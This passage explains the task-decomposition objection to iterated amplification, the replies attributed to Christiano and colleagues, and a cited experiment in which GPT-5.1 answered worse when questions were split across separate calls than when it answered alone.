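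The main objection is that some tasks do not divide into simple, independent parts. For example, a student who reaches a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook has solved many easier problems and built up a feel for the subject. A group of people who each get 15 minutes with one small piece would have to pass on that understanding in writing, and much of it may be hard to put into words. The long debugging tasks that METR describes pose the same difficulty.

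Christiano and colleagues accept that solving an interesting problem in independent parts can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole, but they argue that iterated amplification doesn't need an efficient split. If ten copies of a model working together do 10% better than one copy, their answers can still improve the model. The copies can also work one after another, so the parts need not be independent. Because training discards the split, the finished model may learn to consider the problem as a whole. They add that organisations often do much better than individuals, despite conflicts of interest that copies of a model would not have.

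The first reply works only where splitting helps. On Madhwal and colleagues' questions, GPT-5.1 did worse with separate calls than it did alone, so training on those combined answers would probably have made it worse. The version with the whole split in one prompt is closer to iterated amplification, where the person who combines the answers also has the original question. That version changed GPT-5.1's accuracy by only 0.3 points on average, which would provide almost nothing to learn from. However, these were short factual questions that GPT-5.1 could mostly answer already. Iterated amplification is meant for questions too large for one copy of the model, where splitting has more room to help.

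A developer with a harness can't give the same reply, because the harness has to split every task, and an inefficient split makes each one slower and more expensive. There is also no later stage of training in which the model could learn to do without the split.
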